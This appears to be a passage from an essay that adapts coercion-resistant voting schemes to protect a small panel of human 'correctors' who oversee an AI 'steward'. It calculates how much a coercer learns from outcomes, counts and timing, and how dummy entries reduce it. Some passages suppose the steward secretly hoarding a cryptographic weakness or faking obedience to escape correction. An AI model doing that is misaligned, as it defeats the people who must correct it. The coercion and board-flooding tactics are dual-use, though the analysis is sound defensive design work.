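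On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company had discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies, while testing models it had not yet released. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. They plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

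The statement names no algorithms and gives no methods, so it is not evidence that the Diffie–Hellman assumption has failed. But anyone designing a correction system today can't tell whether the assumption is affected. The statement also shows that AI can find mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that people already rely on. These two companies reported what they found to the US government, but a steward that had gone wrong could find a weakness in the correctors' encryption and keep it secret.

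A correction system should therefore not depend on El Gamal in its present form. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies back the US government's call to adopt the new standards as soon as possible. Adopting them would be only a start for JCJ, because they cover signatures and the exchange of secret keys, but the checkers also have to re-encrypt, shuffle and compare credentials without reading them. Cryptographers would have to build tools for these operations on different mathematics and prove the whole design secure again.

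Signature schemes based on newer mathematics can also have weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The discovery affected no system in use. Anthropic and OpenAI write that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". For a steward, those attempts would have to come from AI systems of similar ability that it could not influence.

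Replacing the encryption later would not protect copies of the old roll that people had already made. Iovino and colleagues suggest listing voters under pseudonyms, so anyone who breaks the encryption years later can't easily connect votes with names. That wouldn't protect Ines, because the man would only need to see that her number was not among the seven. A panel could reduce the risk by showing the roll only to a limited group of verifiers who keep it offline. Fewer people could then check the count, and the panel would have to trust every verifier not to leak a copy.

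## What does a coercer learn from what the AI does next?

Even if the encryption holds, every checker is honest and nobody tells the man anything, he can still see whether the steward does what he ordered and use that as evidence of whether the number Ines gave him is real. Cryptography can't prevent this, because a correction command is meant to change what the steward does. How much he learns depends mostly on the other six correctors.

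### What an ideal election gives away

JCJ's security definition compares a real coercer with an ideal one who sees only the election result. The ideal coercer always receives the voter's real credential, so he can't tell from the credential whether she obeyed. If she evades him, the ideal count ignores any vote he casts with it.

The definition does not specify how well the ideal coercer does, and he may do very well. In the earlier example, the hundred-and-first vote exposed a victim he had ordered to abstain. A victim's choice of candidate can also expose her. If he knows that she wants to vote Democrat and that everyone else will vote Republican, a single Democratic vote gives her away. Juels and colleagues stress that no election scheme can avoid this.

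If a single official had sole power over the steward, no one else's commands could obscure the effect of hers. If she surrendered a fake credential, the coercer would see the steward ignore his command and know at once that the credential was fake. Yet this arrangement could meet JCJ's definition perfectly, because the definition measures only how much better the real coercer does than the ideal one, and the ideal one would already be right every time. That comparison is good for finding leaks in the cryptography, but Ines needs to know how often the ideal coercer would be right.

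### Measuring the coercer's advantage

In *Verifiability, Privacy, and Coercion-Resistance*, Küsters, Truderung and Vogt measure how well a coercer can tell whether a voter obeyed him. He decides whether to believe her based on everything he can see. His advantage, δ, is the probability that he believes she obeyed when she did, minus the probability that he believes it when she didn't, assuming he uses the best possible rule for deciding. At 0 his evidence doesn't help him, and at 1 he can always tell, so a smaller δ means the voter is safer.

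*Achieving Meaningful Efficiency in Coercion-Resistant, Verifiable Internet Voting*, by Spycher, Koenig and colleagues, gives the example of a coercer who pays a voter $100 if he believes her and may harm her if he doesn't. An advantage of 0.8 means that obeying raises her chance of getting the money by up to 80 percentage points. The paper interprets this number as the share of the $100 that she can expect to gain, on average, by obeying instead of cheating the coercer. If he starts with even odds, his chance of guessing correctly whether she obeyed is one half plus half the advantage, or 90 per cent here.

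Even an ideal election scores above zero, because the result alone can expose a voter. A real system can at best match that score. Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2012) found that the Bingo voting system matches it and that ThreeBallot, a paper-based system, does significantly worse. Their calculations required some difficult combinatorics, but a panel of seven is small enough to work out by hand.

### When one approval decides

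The voting papers don't discuss stewards, but the measure also applies to them. Suppose the man can see only whether the command takes effect. If Ines gave him her real credential, the command takes effect when at least three of the other six correctors approve. If she gave him a fake and chose "no change" with her real one, it takes effect only when at least four of them approve. Her choice therefore changes what he sees only when exactly three of the others approve. His advantage equals the probability that this happens, which is the probability that her approval is decisive.

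If each of the six is as likely to approve as not, there are 64 equally likely patterns, and 20 of them contain exactly three approvals. The advantage is 20/64, or 0.31, so the coercer would guess correctly about 66 per cent of the time. If each approves with a probability of only 0.05, the advantage is 20 × 0.05³ × 0.95³, or 0.002. The coercer learns almost nothing in that case, because the command would almost certainly have failed anyway.

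But suppose he already controls three other correctors, and the remaining three each approve with probability 0.05. Ines's approval is decisive only if none of those three approves, so the advantage is 0.95³, or about 0.86. If the command fails, he knows she deceived him, because his three approvals and a real credential from her would have been enough.

The table adds what happens if the checkers also publish the number of valid approvals.

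| Situation | Advantage if he sees only the outcome | Advantage if he also sees the number of approvals |
|---|---|---|
| One corrector decides alone | 1 | 1 |
| Four of seven must approve; each of the other six does so with probability 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Four of seven must approve; each of the other six does so with probability 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.74 |
| Four of seven must approve; he controls three others, and the last three each approve with probability 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

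In the third row, publishing the number of approvals removes Ines's protection. If she evades, there is a 74 per cent chance (0.95⁶) that nobody approves, and a published zero proves that she didn't obey, since her real credential would have made it at least one. In the other two rows with seven correctors, the most likely number of approvals from her colleagues is three, which is the number that makes hers decisive, so the exact count doesn't improve the coercer's best guess about whether she obeyed.

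Ines's fake credential prevents a command only when her approval would have been decisive, and those are the cases that expose her. The coercer also chooses when to make threats, and he has little reason to threaten anyone over a command that is almost sure to fail. The reassuring 0.002 figure therefore describes an attack that few people would attempt. A competent coercer would control three correctors first and then come to Ines for the fourth approval.

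The same calculation applies when he orders her to stay silent. If the steward is misbehaving so obviously that each of the other six approves a restriction with probability 0.8, his advantage is only 0.08, because the restriction will probably pass with or without her. But if he has already silenced three of the six, the restriction needs approval from Ines and all three of the others, and his advantage rises to 0.51.

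*B-Privacy* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2025) studies what a vote-buyer can infer from a published result. In its model, a voter weighs the bribe, multiplied by how much her vote changes her chance of being paid, against the value she places on the outcome, multiplied by how much her vote changes the chance of that outcome. If only the winner is public, her vote changes both chances equally, so she sells it only if the bribe is worth more to her than the outcome.

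Under the model, if the count is published, Ines's choice in the third row of the table would change the man's verdict with probability 0.74 but the outcome with probability only 0.002. A bribe worth about 1/340 of what she thinks is at stake would therefore be enough, as would an equivalent threat if she weighs it that coldly. If the count is hidden, the bribe or threat has to match the full value of the outcome, though a threat to her son may matter more to her than the outcome does.

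### Using the steward to test a credential

A coercer with three accomplices on the panel can also test Ines's number on a harmless command, such as slowing the steward slightly for an hour. His accomplices approve the command, and he adds an approval with her number. If the steward slows down, the number is probably real, and he can save it for the command he cares about.

If Ines knows which command he picked, she can pass this test by privately approving the same one with her real credential, so that the steward slows down as he expects. But he doesn't have to tell her, and if he picks at random from a list of ten harmless commands, she has one chance in ten of matching it.

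The panel could consider only one proposal in each window and announce it beforehand. Ines would then know which command the coercer might be testing, but he could toss a coin to decide whether to withhold the approval. If he withheld it and the command still passed, he would suspect that she had approved it herself. She would have to guess whether he had withheld it, and she would be wrong half the time.

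The attack needs three accomplices, and a panel with three corrupt members out of seven is already seriously compromised. It also produces pointless proposals that the honest correctors might notice. Still, it undermines the assumption that a coercer can't test a credential. In an ordinary election he can rarely test one, because he can seldom arrange for a single vote to decide the result.

### Threatening four people at once

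A coercer without accomplices could threaten four correctors and demand a credential from each. Suppose the other three firmly oppose his command. The command passes if all four victims obey. If it fails, he knows that at least one victim gave him a fake, but not which one.

The coercer may learn little about any one of the four people from the command's failure. If he thought beforehand that each had a 10 per cent chance of deceiving him, independently of the others, that probability rises to 29 per cent. If he started at 50 per cent, it rises only to 53 per cent. He would learn more if the number of approvals were published, because three approvals would mean that exactly one person had deceived him, and none would mean that all four had.

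Each corrector who uses a fake also makes the others' fakes harder to detect. Suppose again that the three correctors the coercer hasn't threatened each approve with probability 0.05. If the other three victims are sure to obey, his advantage over Ines is 0.86. If each of them has an even chance of using a fake, his advantage falls to 0.16, because the command will probably fail whatever she does.

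But he could threaten to punish all four families if the command fails, without finding out who deceived him. If Ines expects at least one of the others to use a fake, she has no reason to obey, because the punishment will come anyway. If she expects all of them to obey, her fake would get all four families punished, including the three whose members did what he asked. The same threat could therefore lead all four to obey or all four to resist, depending on what they expect of one another. The panel should agree in advance that everyone under threat will use a fake, and each member should know that the others have agreed.

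Breckenridge and colleagues prove that a briber gains nothing by linking the payments of different voters. Their proof assumes that each voter cares only about her own chance of being paid. That may be reasonable for strangers who hold the same cryptocurrency, but seven correctors who work together may also care about what happens to one another.

Punishing everyone also weakens the coercer's later threats, since people learn that obeying doesn't keep their families safe. This might restrain someone who plans to come back, but it would do little to restrain a group that only needs the steward out of the way for one night.

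### Larger panels

With more correctors, any one approval is less likely to decide the outcome. If a simple majority is enough and each of the other correctors has a 50% chance of approving, the coercer's advantage is 0.31 for seven correctors, 0.16 for 25 and 0.08 for 101. Halving the advantage takes roughly four times as many correctors.

A larger panel also helps against a coercer who controls everyone he needs except Ines. On a panel of 25 with a quorum of 13, he would have to control twelve others. If the remaining twelve each approved with probability 0.05, his advantage would be 0.54, compared with 0.86 on the panel of seven. The greater benefit is probably that he would have to corrupt or frighten twelve others without any of them reporting him. But 25 people are harder to assemble in an emergency, and all would need secure registration and time alone.

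### Hiding the count

Voting researchers call a system tally-hiding if it reveals only the final result that people need. *Secure Order Based Voting Using Distributed Tallying* (2022) illustrates why small elections need this with an example in which Alice promises Bob her vote in a university senate election, and the full tally then shows that nobody voted for him. *Kite* (2025), a design for delegating votes privately, has an option to reveal only the winner when few delegates take part.

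*Risk-Limiting Tallies* (Jamroga, Roenne and colleagues, 2019) describes a trick that a hidden count also defeats. The coercer orders people to vote for a candidate with no support, which wastes votes that would have gone to his main opponent. If that candidate gets no votes, the coercer knows that they disobeyed. A coercer who wants to block a restriction could likewise order Ines to approve some other command that no colleague would choose. If the checkers publish the number of approvals for each command, a count of zero shows him that she disobeyed. If they publish only which command reached the quorum, he learns only that his chosen command failed, which would have happened even if she had obeyed.

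JCJ decrypts every valid choice, so hiding the count would require a different last step, which the tools described earlier could provide. For a single proposal, an approval could be an encrypted 2 and "no change" an encrypted 1. After dropping the invalid entries, the checkers multiply the remaining encrypted choices to get an encryption of 2 raised to the number of approvals. Three approvals give 2³ = 8, and four give 2⁴ = 16.

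The checkers then encrypt the four results that would meet the quorum: 2⁴, 2⁵, 2⁶ and 2⁷, whose remainders after division by 23 are 16, 9, 18 and 13. They shuffle these and compare each one with the product, using the plaintext equivalence test. The command passes if one matches and fails if none do. The shuffle hides which of the four matched, so nobody learns whether there were four approvals or seven. This combination would need its own security proof.

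Jamroga and colleagues propose a simpler way to hide part of the count. The authorities open ballots in random order and stop once they have strong statistical evidence of who won. A threatened voter can then claim that her ballot is among the unopened ones. This suits a large election with a clear winner, but seven entries are too few for useful statistics.

Breckenridge and colleagues consider the margin of victory and the turnout essential to public trust, so instead of hiding the count, they propose publishing the true winner with a slightly randomised count. They simulated bribery in 3,582 past votes of organisations whose members vote in proportion to the cryptocurrency tokens they hold. Announcing only the winner made bribery 2.9 times as expensive on average as publishing every vote. It made bribery 14.2 times as expensive where at least five voters would have had to switch sides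 to change the result.

A panel of seven is never in that safer group, because four switches can always change its result. The randomised count wouldn't help much either. In the simulations, the random change was usually at most a tenth of the total vote, or less than one approval for seven correctors. A larger change would hide Ines but make the published number nearly meaningless.

The panel should therefore announce only the outcome, even though the public and the correctors, including those who wanted a shutdown, would not know whether it had failed by one approval or by four.

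Correctors should also have equal votes, because exact totals can reveal individual choices when votes are weighted. If the panel's chair had a vote and a half, for example, a total ending in a half would show how the chair had voted. Breckenridge and colleagues tested exact totals from weighted voting and could identify at least one voter's choice with certainty in 81 per cent of 3,844 proposals.

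### Delay and batching

The steward could wait a week before carrying out a command. This wouldn't reduce the coercer's advantage, because he would eventually see the same outcome. It would give Ines time to move her family or report the threat, as long as he didn't notice during the wait that the command had already failed. The panel would have to keep the result secret all week, and an urgent restriction couldn't wait that long.

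Batching means carrying out several commands at once so that their effects blend together. If the panel changed twenty limits on the steward's work on the same day, an outsider who saw the steward running a little more slowly couldn't easily tell which changes had passed. If the man could detect his command's effect only half the time, and never mistook anything else for it, his advantage would fall by half. But he would easily notice a shutdown.

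The steward could also pause some of its functions at random, for maintenance or as a drill, so that a pause wouldn't prove that a command had passed. If it randomly paused its watch over the grid a tenth of the time, an advantage of 0.31 would fall to 0.28. Halving the advantage would mean pausing the watch half the time, which would give the man much of what he wanted without any threat. Random pauses make sense only for functions that the steward can safely neglect.

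### A steward that pretends to comply

A bolder remedy would be for the steward to pretend to obey. When the checkers voided the man's approval, the steward would appear to stop watching the grid, perhaps by blanking the control room screens, but secretly continue. He would believe Ines and leave her family alone. He might even go ahead with his attack and be caught. Fake credentials already depend on Ines lying to him, so it may seem odd to object to the steward supporting her lie.

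Pretending to obey would be very difficult in practice. The steward would first have to know when to pretend. The checkers could tell it that a command would have passed if the invalid approvals had counted, but not whether those approvals were coerced, mistyped or part of a dummy command. Since any random number works as a fake credential, an outsider could make the steward fake a shutdown by submitting four invalid approvals for one.

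The man can also read the public record, so blank screens won't convince him that the steward has shut down if the published certificate shows that the command failed. To fool him, the checkers would have to keep the result secret or publish a false one, and then outsiders could no longer verify that the steward obeys the correctors. The steward also can't fake obedience to every command. If it runs the power grid, a convincing shutdown might require it to cut the power.

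The most serious objection is that a steward built to fake obedience could use the same ability to escape correction. Suppose Ines and three colleagues sincerely order a shutdown and the screens go blank. They couldn't tell whether the steward had stopped or was treating them as victims of a coercer. The steward could tell them the truth through a private signal, but a coercer could force them to reveal it. Developers would also have to make the steward good at misrepresenting what it is doing, which correctors need to be able to check. Ines's lie about a number doesn't create this problem, because everyone can still see whether the steward follows a valid certificate.

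The steward could instead always refuse to tell outsiders whether it was watching a particular laboratory, whatever the panel had decided. Outsiders would then learn nothing from a refusal, and the steward wouldn't have to deceive anyone. The panel would need to restrict who could read the certificates for such commands, so fewer people could verify them. Refusing to answer would protect Ines if the man had no other way to observe the result, but not if he had ordered a shutdown and the steward was still running.

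## What does a coercer learn from the records?

Even when the man can learn nothing from the steward's next action, he can read the public record and see how many entries arrived, when they arrived, and how many the checkers dropped. With only seven people on the roll, those numbers can be enough to expose her.

### When hers is the only invalid entry

Suppose each corrector submits one entry in every window and nobody else submits anything. If Ines obeys, the man uses her real credential, and the record holds seven entries, all valid. If she gives him a fake and secretly uses her real one, the record holds eight, and the checkers drop one. His advantage is 1, because he can always tell which happened. *Coercion-resistance in electronic voting* (Yang, 2023) describes the same problem in elections.

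The remedy is to add dummy commands. Clarkson and colleagues suggest that each tabulation teller could similarly post a random number of votes with invalid credentials. Suppose one checker secretly picks a number from 0 to 99, with every number equally likely, and submits that many dummies. If Ines obeys, the checkers drop between 0 and 99 entries. If she evades, they drop between 1 and 100. Any number from 1 to 99 is equally likely in both cases, so the man can't use it to work out whether she obeyed.

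His best rule is to believe her unless he sees 100. He then believes her always when she obeys and 99 per cent of the time when she doesn't, so his advantage is 0.01. More generally, if the number of dummies ranges from 0 to *m*, his advantage is 1/(*m* + 1).

The checker must pick a new number for each window. Otherwise the man could compare the day he threatened Ines with the day before. He could also bribe the checker to reveal the number, so several checkers should add dummies independently. He can subtract the numbers he has bought, but one honest checker is enough to keep his advantage at 0.01. A second honest checker doesn't lower his advantage further, but it does mean he can be certain less often. If both pick from 0 to 99, he can be sure Ines deceived him only when both pick 99, which happens once in 10,000 windows.

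Repeated use is a bigger problem. Suppose the man keeps Ines's fake credential and uses it every day, while one honest checker adds between 0 and 99 dummies. His advantage grows to about 0.10 after ten windows and 0.63 after a hundred. To keep it to 0.10 over a year of daily windows, the checker would have to pick the number of dummies from a range of 0 to about 3,500.

Dummies also fail to protect a corrector who is ordered to stay silent, because anyone can see how many entries in JCJ matched the roll. If the other six correctors always submit valid entries, a seventh match shows that Ines disobeyed, as the hundred-and-first vote did in the earlier example. Daily entries from every corrector make hers look ordinary, but they also make this test reliable. The checkers would have to hide the number of valid entries to defeat it.

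### What repeat votes give away

JCJ's checkers remove duplicates in public, so anyone can see how many people voted again. Cortier and colleagues use an extreme example to show how this can expose a voter. In an election between A and B, everyone who votes for A votes once, and everyone who votes for B votes twice.

Suppose six other people vote for A and four for B, producing four repeat votes. The table shows what the coercer sees if Alice follows JCJ's instructions for evading him, which tell her to vote once with her real credential.

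| Alice wants | He orders | If she obeys | If she evades |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 4 votes for B, 4 repeats | 5 votes for B, 4 repeats |
| A | B | 5 votes for B, 4 repeats | 4 votes for B, 4 repeats |

The coercer can tell the difference in both cases. Alice could try to blend in by voting twice whenever she votes for B. That would work when she wants B, because there would be five votes and five repeats, but it wouldn't help when she wants A. The coercer deliberately casts only one vote for B with the credential she gives him, and if that vote had counted, B would have one more vote than there were repeats.

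Real voters are less predictable, but a coercer gains some evidence whenever people's choices are linked to how often they vote. Yang reports that only about 2 per cent of Estonia's internet voters vote again, so the leak would normally be small. But if a rumour of a technical fault persuaded everyone else to vote again, the coerced voter might be the only person to vote just once. Yang points out that the coercer could start the rumour. For a panel, a forged security warning telling correctors to resubmit their entries would have the same effect.

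### Sorting the entries without reading them

With CHide, Cortier and colleagues' repair, the checkers no longer remove anything in public. CHide encrypts each credential one binary digit at a time. The checkers can then jointly compute an encrypted answer to a simple question about two encrypted digits, such as whether both are 1. They can combine many of these steps to compare whole credentials and sort a list without learning its contents.

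The checkers put the ballots and the roll into one list and sort it by credential. Ballots with the same credential stay in order of arrival, followed by any matching roll entry. The table shows this for the earlier election with Ann, Ben and Cleo, after the thief's ballot has failed its proof.

| Credential | Item | Is the next item a roll entry with the same credential? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ben's vote for Blue | No |
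| 3 | Ben's later vote for Red | Yes |
| 3 | Ben's roll entry | No |
| 9 | Ann's vote for Blue | Yes |
| 9 | Ann's roll entry | No |
| 12 | Cleo's roll entry | No |
| 13 | Coercer's first vote for Red | No |
| 13 | Coercer's second vote for Red | No |
| 16 | Outsider's vote for Blue | No |

Only the two ballots with a "yes" should count. Everything in the table stays encrypted, so the checkers see neither the credentials nor the answers. They use each encrypted answer to turn the choice beside it into a blank if the answer is "no", then shuffle the list and decrypt it. The decrypted list contains one vote for Red, one for Blue and four blanks. The coercer can work out that four of the six ballots didn't count, but not how many were repeats and how many had fake credentials.

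CHide still reveals the total number of ballots and the number of valid ones, so it doesn't by itself protect Ines when the man orders her to stay silent. A panel could combine it with the hidden count from the last section, where an approval is an encrypted 2, "no change" is an encrypted 1, and the checkers multiply the choices. If CHide's blank were also a 1, an invalid entry would have the same effect as "no change". The checkers could then multiply all the entries without revealing how many were valid. The man would learn only the outcome and the total number of entries, and dummies would hide whether that total included an entry from Ines. This combination is an inference from the two designs, and cryptographers would have to prove it secure.

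CHide's main drawback is computing time. Yang estimates that a count with three checkers and ten voters takes 0.43 seconds of processor time in JCJ and 6.8 minutes in CHide. With 100 voters, the figures are 38 seconds and 3.3 hours. With a million voters, CHide needs less processor time than JCJ, 30 years against about 120, because sorting a long list takes less work than comparing every pair of items in it.

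The first version of CHide compared every pair. Aranha, Battagliola and Roy proposed a faster method in *Faster coercion-resistant e-voting by encrypted sorting*, and CHide's designers independently added sorting too. Aranha and colleagues shuffle the list before sorting it, so the checkers can openly decrypt the result of each comparison. Without that shuffle, a coercer with an unusually large fake credential could see where it ended up in the sorted list. Aranha and colleagues estimate that, for an election about the size of Estonia's, their method needs roughly 13,000 times fewer joint operations than the first version of CHide.

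### Smaller groups

Civitas reduces the number of comparisons by dividing voters into blocks, like election precincts. The registrar publicly assigns each voter to a block, and each ballot names its block in plain text. The tellers compare each ballot only with others in the same block. Clarkson and colleagues used blocks of 100 voters in most of their tests.

Cortier and colleagues observe that Civitas reveals the number of invalid and repeated votes for each block instead of for the whole election, so a coercer who knows his victim's block can ignore the others. Civitas also requires a voter who votes again to show which earlier ballot she is replacing, so a coercer can see repeat votes while voting is still open and adjust his own.

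Using blocks also leaves fewer dummies in each block. Suppose the authorities add between 0 and 99 dummies to an election and scatter them at random over ten blocks. A coercer who watches only his victim's block has an advantage of about 0.1, ten times what he would have without blocks. To restore the protection, the authorities would have to add up to 99 dummies to every block.

*A new approach towards coercion-resistant remote e-voting in linear time* (Spycher, Koenig and colleagues, 2011) in effect shrinks the block to a single voter. Each ballot contains an encrypted pointer to one entry on the roll, so the checkers need to compare it with only that entry. The coercer learns how many ballots pointed to his victim. The authorities therefore add a random number of fake ballots for every voter, and the coercer has to guess whether the total includes one more. Spycher and colleagues think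 he could hardly do so from one observation or even a few, but leave the proof to later work. A panel that met every day for years would give him many more observations than that.

A group of seven correctors doesn't need blocks. But if a steward had several hundred correctors in regional panels, publishing each panel's records separately would have the same effect as using blocks, and each panel would need its own dummies.

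### Entries that carry a mark

A coercer who can recognise the entry he ordered doesn't need to count entries, so the list of commands is fixed. Clarkson and colleagues know of no way to stop a coercer from dictating a unique write-in vote and looking for it in the results, so Civitas doesn't allow write-ins.

Even when voters choose from a fixed list, their choices can sometimes identify them. Civitas lets voters rank candidates, and Clarkson and colleagues warn that rankings need extra protection because they can carry hidden messages. Ten candidates can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, so a coercer could assign each voter in a large city a different order for the unimportant places at the bottom.

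Correction commands could have the same weakness if they included adjustable settings. A command to cut the steward's computing power to any percentage with two decimal places would have about 10,000 versions. The man could tell Ines to choose 41.37 per cent, then look for that figure. A panel should offer only a few fixed levels, such as 75, 50 and 25 per cent. It should also count each proposal separately, because an entry that answered ten yes-or-no questions at once could contain any of 1,024 patterns.

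A short list makes it harder to respond to an unexpected problem. The panel could add commands through a slower public procedure, as long as it fixed the list before each window opened. It should not let correctors attach comments to their entries. If the panel published its members' reasons for a decision word for word, the man could dictate an odd phrase to Ines and look for it in the published text. One person could summarise the reasons in their own words, though the panel would have to trust that person not to pass on the originals.

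### Who sent an entry, and when

Hiding what an entry contains doesn't help Ines if the man can see her send it. Civitas, like JCJ, relies on anonymous channels, but its prototype doesn't include one. Clarkson and colleagues suggest using an existing anonymity network such as Tor, which passes messages through several volunteers' computers. They think timing attacks are unlikely because a vote fits into about three packets of data.

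That may be too optimistic for a panel of seven. Tor forwards messages quickly so that people can use it to browse the web. If Ines's device contacts Tor at 2.14 a.m. and a new entry appears on the public record seconds later, the man hardly needs to trace the packets in between. A steward that ran the telephone network could notice the same thing.

Spycher and colleagues describe a version of this attack that doesn't require watching the network. The coercer knows when his victim was alone, counts the ballots that arrived during that time, and compares the number with the counts for other periods of the same length. Dummies that give excellent protection over a whole day give much less over a few minutes. Suppose a hundred dummies arrive at random moments during a 24-hour window. If Ines was alone for only ten minutes, the man's advantage is about 0.5, because half the time no dummy arrives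 in such a short period. If she was alone for an hour, it is about 0.2.

The simplest remedy is to keep arrival times off the public record. Independent relays could collect the entries, shuffle them and publish them all when the window closes. Correctors would then need a short period to check that their entries had arrived and resubmit any that were missing. This extra period would delay the result in an emergency.

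Ines's device could also send a message of the same size every hour, whether she had used it or not. Most of the messages would be empty, and the relays would discard them. Someone watching her connection would see the same traffic every day. The device would have to keep sending while the man was in the room, since a gap followed by a burst of messages would attract attention.

### The price of noise

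Every dummy adds to the checkers' work. With *N* entries and *n* people on the roll, JCJ needs up to *N*(*N* − 1)/2 comparisons to find duplicates and *N* × *n* to find invalid credentials.

Because the panel is so small, it can add many dummy entries as noise. Seven correctors' entries, 99 dummies and the man's entry make 107. The table gives the number of comparisons for this and other cases. The times are for one processor core and assume 2.5 milliseconds per comparison, derived from Yang's estimates for JCJ.

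| Entries | Comparisons to find duplicates | Comparisons with a roll of seven | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 70 | 0.3 seconds |
| 107 | 5,671 | 749 | 16 seconds |
| 3,507 | 6,147,771 | 24,549 | 4.3 hours |
| 1,000,000 | about 500 billion | 7 million | about 40 years |

The third row contains enough dummies to protect Ines through a year of daily threats, and the work would take about two minutes spread over 128 cores. CHide would take more computation, but 107 entries and a roll of seven make a shorter list than Yang's 100-voter example, which took 3.3 hours. Those 3.3 hours would shrink to less than two minutes on 128 cores, plus the time the checkers spend exchanging messages.

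The last row shows a weakness in the scheme. The public record has to accept every properly formed entry, because rejecting fakes on arrival would expose them. Someone who wanted to prevent a shutdown could therefore submit a million random credentials instead of coercing Ines. Koenig, Haenni and Fischli, in *Preventing Board Flooding Attacks in Coercion-Resistant Electronic Voting Schemes*, call this a major problem that seems to be built into JCJ's approach. Even 128 cores would need almost four months to finish the count.

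Some faster methods are unsafe. One early proposal raises every credential to the same secret power and looks for equal results, which avoids comparing pairs. A coercer can defeat it by submitting both the credential he received and its square. If Ines gave him 13, he would submit 13 and 8, the remainder when 13² is divided by 23. With a secret power of 3, these become 12 and 6, and the second is still the square of the first, since 12² also leaves 6. With numbers of realistic size, no other pair is likely to be related in this way, so he can pick out his own. He then checks whether the 12 appears among the transformed credentials from the roll. If it doesn't, Ines gave him a fake.

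*Coercion-Resistant Voting in Linear Time via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Rønne, Atashpendar and colleagues, 2019) proposes avoiding the problem with a kind of encryption that allows any calculation on hidden data. The checkers would scramble each credential with a secret formula that doesn't preserve such relations, then decrypt only the scrambled values. The amount of computation would grow in proportion to the number of entries, and the encryption might also withstand quantum computers. But the paper leaves the security proofs to future work and describes some of the necessary tools as still inefficient.

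Koenig and colleagues instead limit who can submit. Their registrars give each voter some dummy credentials along with the real one, and the public record accepts only issued credentials, each of them once. A flood of random values would therefore be rejected. But Ines could no longer invent a fake. If every corrector received three dummies, the man would demand four credentials and know that one was real. The number therefore has to vary and stay secret, and a voter who receives very few is still vulnerable to coercion. A vote-buyer could also pay for each credential, which would reward people for including the real one.

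Clarkson and colleagues suggest rate limits, computational puzzles or a secret admission code for each block. Puzzles would do little against an attacker with enormous computing power, and a coercer could demand the code from a corrector. If each corrector had a fixed number of admission tickets, a coercer could silence her by taking them all.

A panel might do better to limit devices instead of people. Suppose only ten of the simple submission devices described earlier could add entries, each at most once a minute. A 24-hour window could then contain at most 14,400 entries, and 128 cores could finish JCJ's comparisons in about 34 minutes. The record must not show which device sent an entry, or the man could match it to a place where Ines had been. He could still try to keep every device busy until the window closed, but he would need people at all ten, where others could see them.

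## Could correctors be protected without fake credentials?

Fake credentials are hard for a small panel to use. Ines has to register in private, hide a secret for years and lie to a man who is threatening her, and somebody has to keep supplying dummies. Voting researchers have looked for ways to spare people some of this. Ines might vote again once the man has gone, have someone cancel the approval he forced, or mark it as forced with a signal that needs no stored secret.

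### Voting again after the coercer leaves

Estonia, which has offered internet voting since 2005, relies on revoting. A voter who has cast a ballot under pressure can cast another later, and only the last one counts. Under the same rule, Ines could approve the man's command in front of him at noon and replace it with "no change" that night.

This protects her only if he can't see the replacement. A trusted body could sort the ballots in private, but then nobody else could check its work. *Improved Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections through Deniable Re-Voting* (Achenbach, Kempka and colleagues, 2015) extended JCJ so that several authorities jointly mark the replaced ballots in encrypted form, shuffle everything and only then decrypt the marks. The authorities have to compare every pair of ballots. *VOTEAGAIN* (Lueks, Querejeta-Azurmendi and Troncoso, 2020) estimates that this would take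 1.8 years on one processor core for an election the size of the Iowa Democratic caucus, with 176,574 voters. The VoteAgain design proposed in that paper would need less than 14 minutes.

In VoteAgain, a polling authority checks the voter's identity each time she votes and gives her a one-time token. The token contains two encrypted numbers, one identifying the voter and one that rises by one with each vote. After voting closes, a tally server shuffles the ballots, decrypts these numbers and keeps each voter's last ballot.

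A coercer could get around the shuffle by making someone vote exactly 1,009 times and then looking for a group of 1,009 ballots. The tally server therefore adds dummies first. Suppose a coercer makes one of two voters cast two ballots, and the public record ends up with four. The groups contain two ballots each if she obeyed, or three and one if she cast a third. The server adds two dummy voters with four ballots between them, so that in both cases the groups contain one, two, two and three ballots. The number of dummies depends only on the number of voters and ballots, which the coercer already knows.

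VoteAgain gains speed by requiring voters to trust both the polling authority and the tally server, either of which could expose a voter who had revoted. A panel of seven has few ballots to compare, so it would do better with the slower design, which spreads trust over several authorities.

Lueks and colleagues compare what revoting and fake credentials require:

| Requirement | Fake credentials | Revoting |
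|---|---|---|
| No coercion during registration | Yes | No |
| Voter must hide a secret | Yes | No |
| Voter must lie convincingly | Yes | No |
| Voter needs time alone during voting | Yes | Yes |
| That time must come after the coercion | No | Yes |
| Coercer cannot take or copy the voter's proof of identity | During registration | Throughout voting |

Ines might still have to lie if the man asked whether she had voted since his visit. She would also need time alone after the coercion, which is harder to guarantee. If he arrives half an hour before the decision window closes and stays until the end, the approval he forces is her last one, so it counts. Lueks and colleagues argue that such attacks are hard to carry out on a large scale because the coercer has to watch every victim until voting closes, but a man coercing a panel may have to watch only one person.

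Revoting also works only if the original vote hasn't taken effect. An election result takes effect after the count, but an emergency pause takes effect at once, and Ines can't replace an approval that the steward has already acted on. She could ask the panel to reverse the command, but that would take a new quorum, and the power might already be off. A waiting period before each command would give her longer to change her approval, but the man could wait until it ended.

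### Cancelling a vote cast with real keys

In *Votexx Extreme Coercion Resistance*, Chaum, Carback and colleagues consider a worse case, in which the coercer has all of the voter's keys. They accept an old principle of the field that a remote system can't tell a voter from an attacker who knows and has everything she does. The system therefore can't count her vote and reject his, but it can let either of them cancel the vote, which the paper calls nullification.

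The voting system, VoteXX, works like this for a yes-or-no question:

1. At registration, the voter chooses two passphrases, one that produces her "yes" key and one that produces her "no" key. An official asks for a few single characters to confirm that she knows them.
2. The election authority, a group of trustees, shuffles the pairs of public keys so that nobody can link them to names.
3. To vote yes, she signs with her "yes" key. Her ballot stays encrypted until voting closes.
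4. The authority publishes a provisional count, which shows the anonymous keys that voted.
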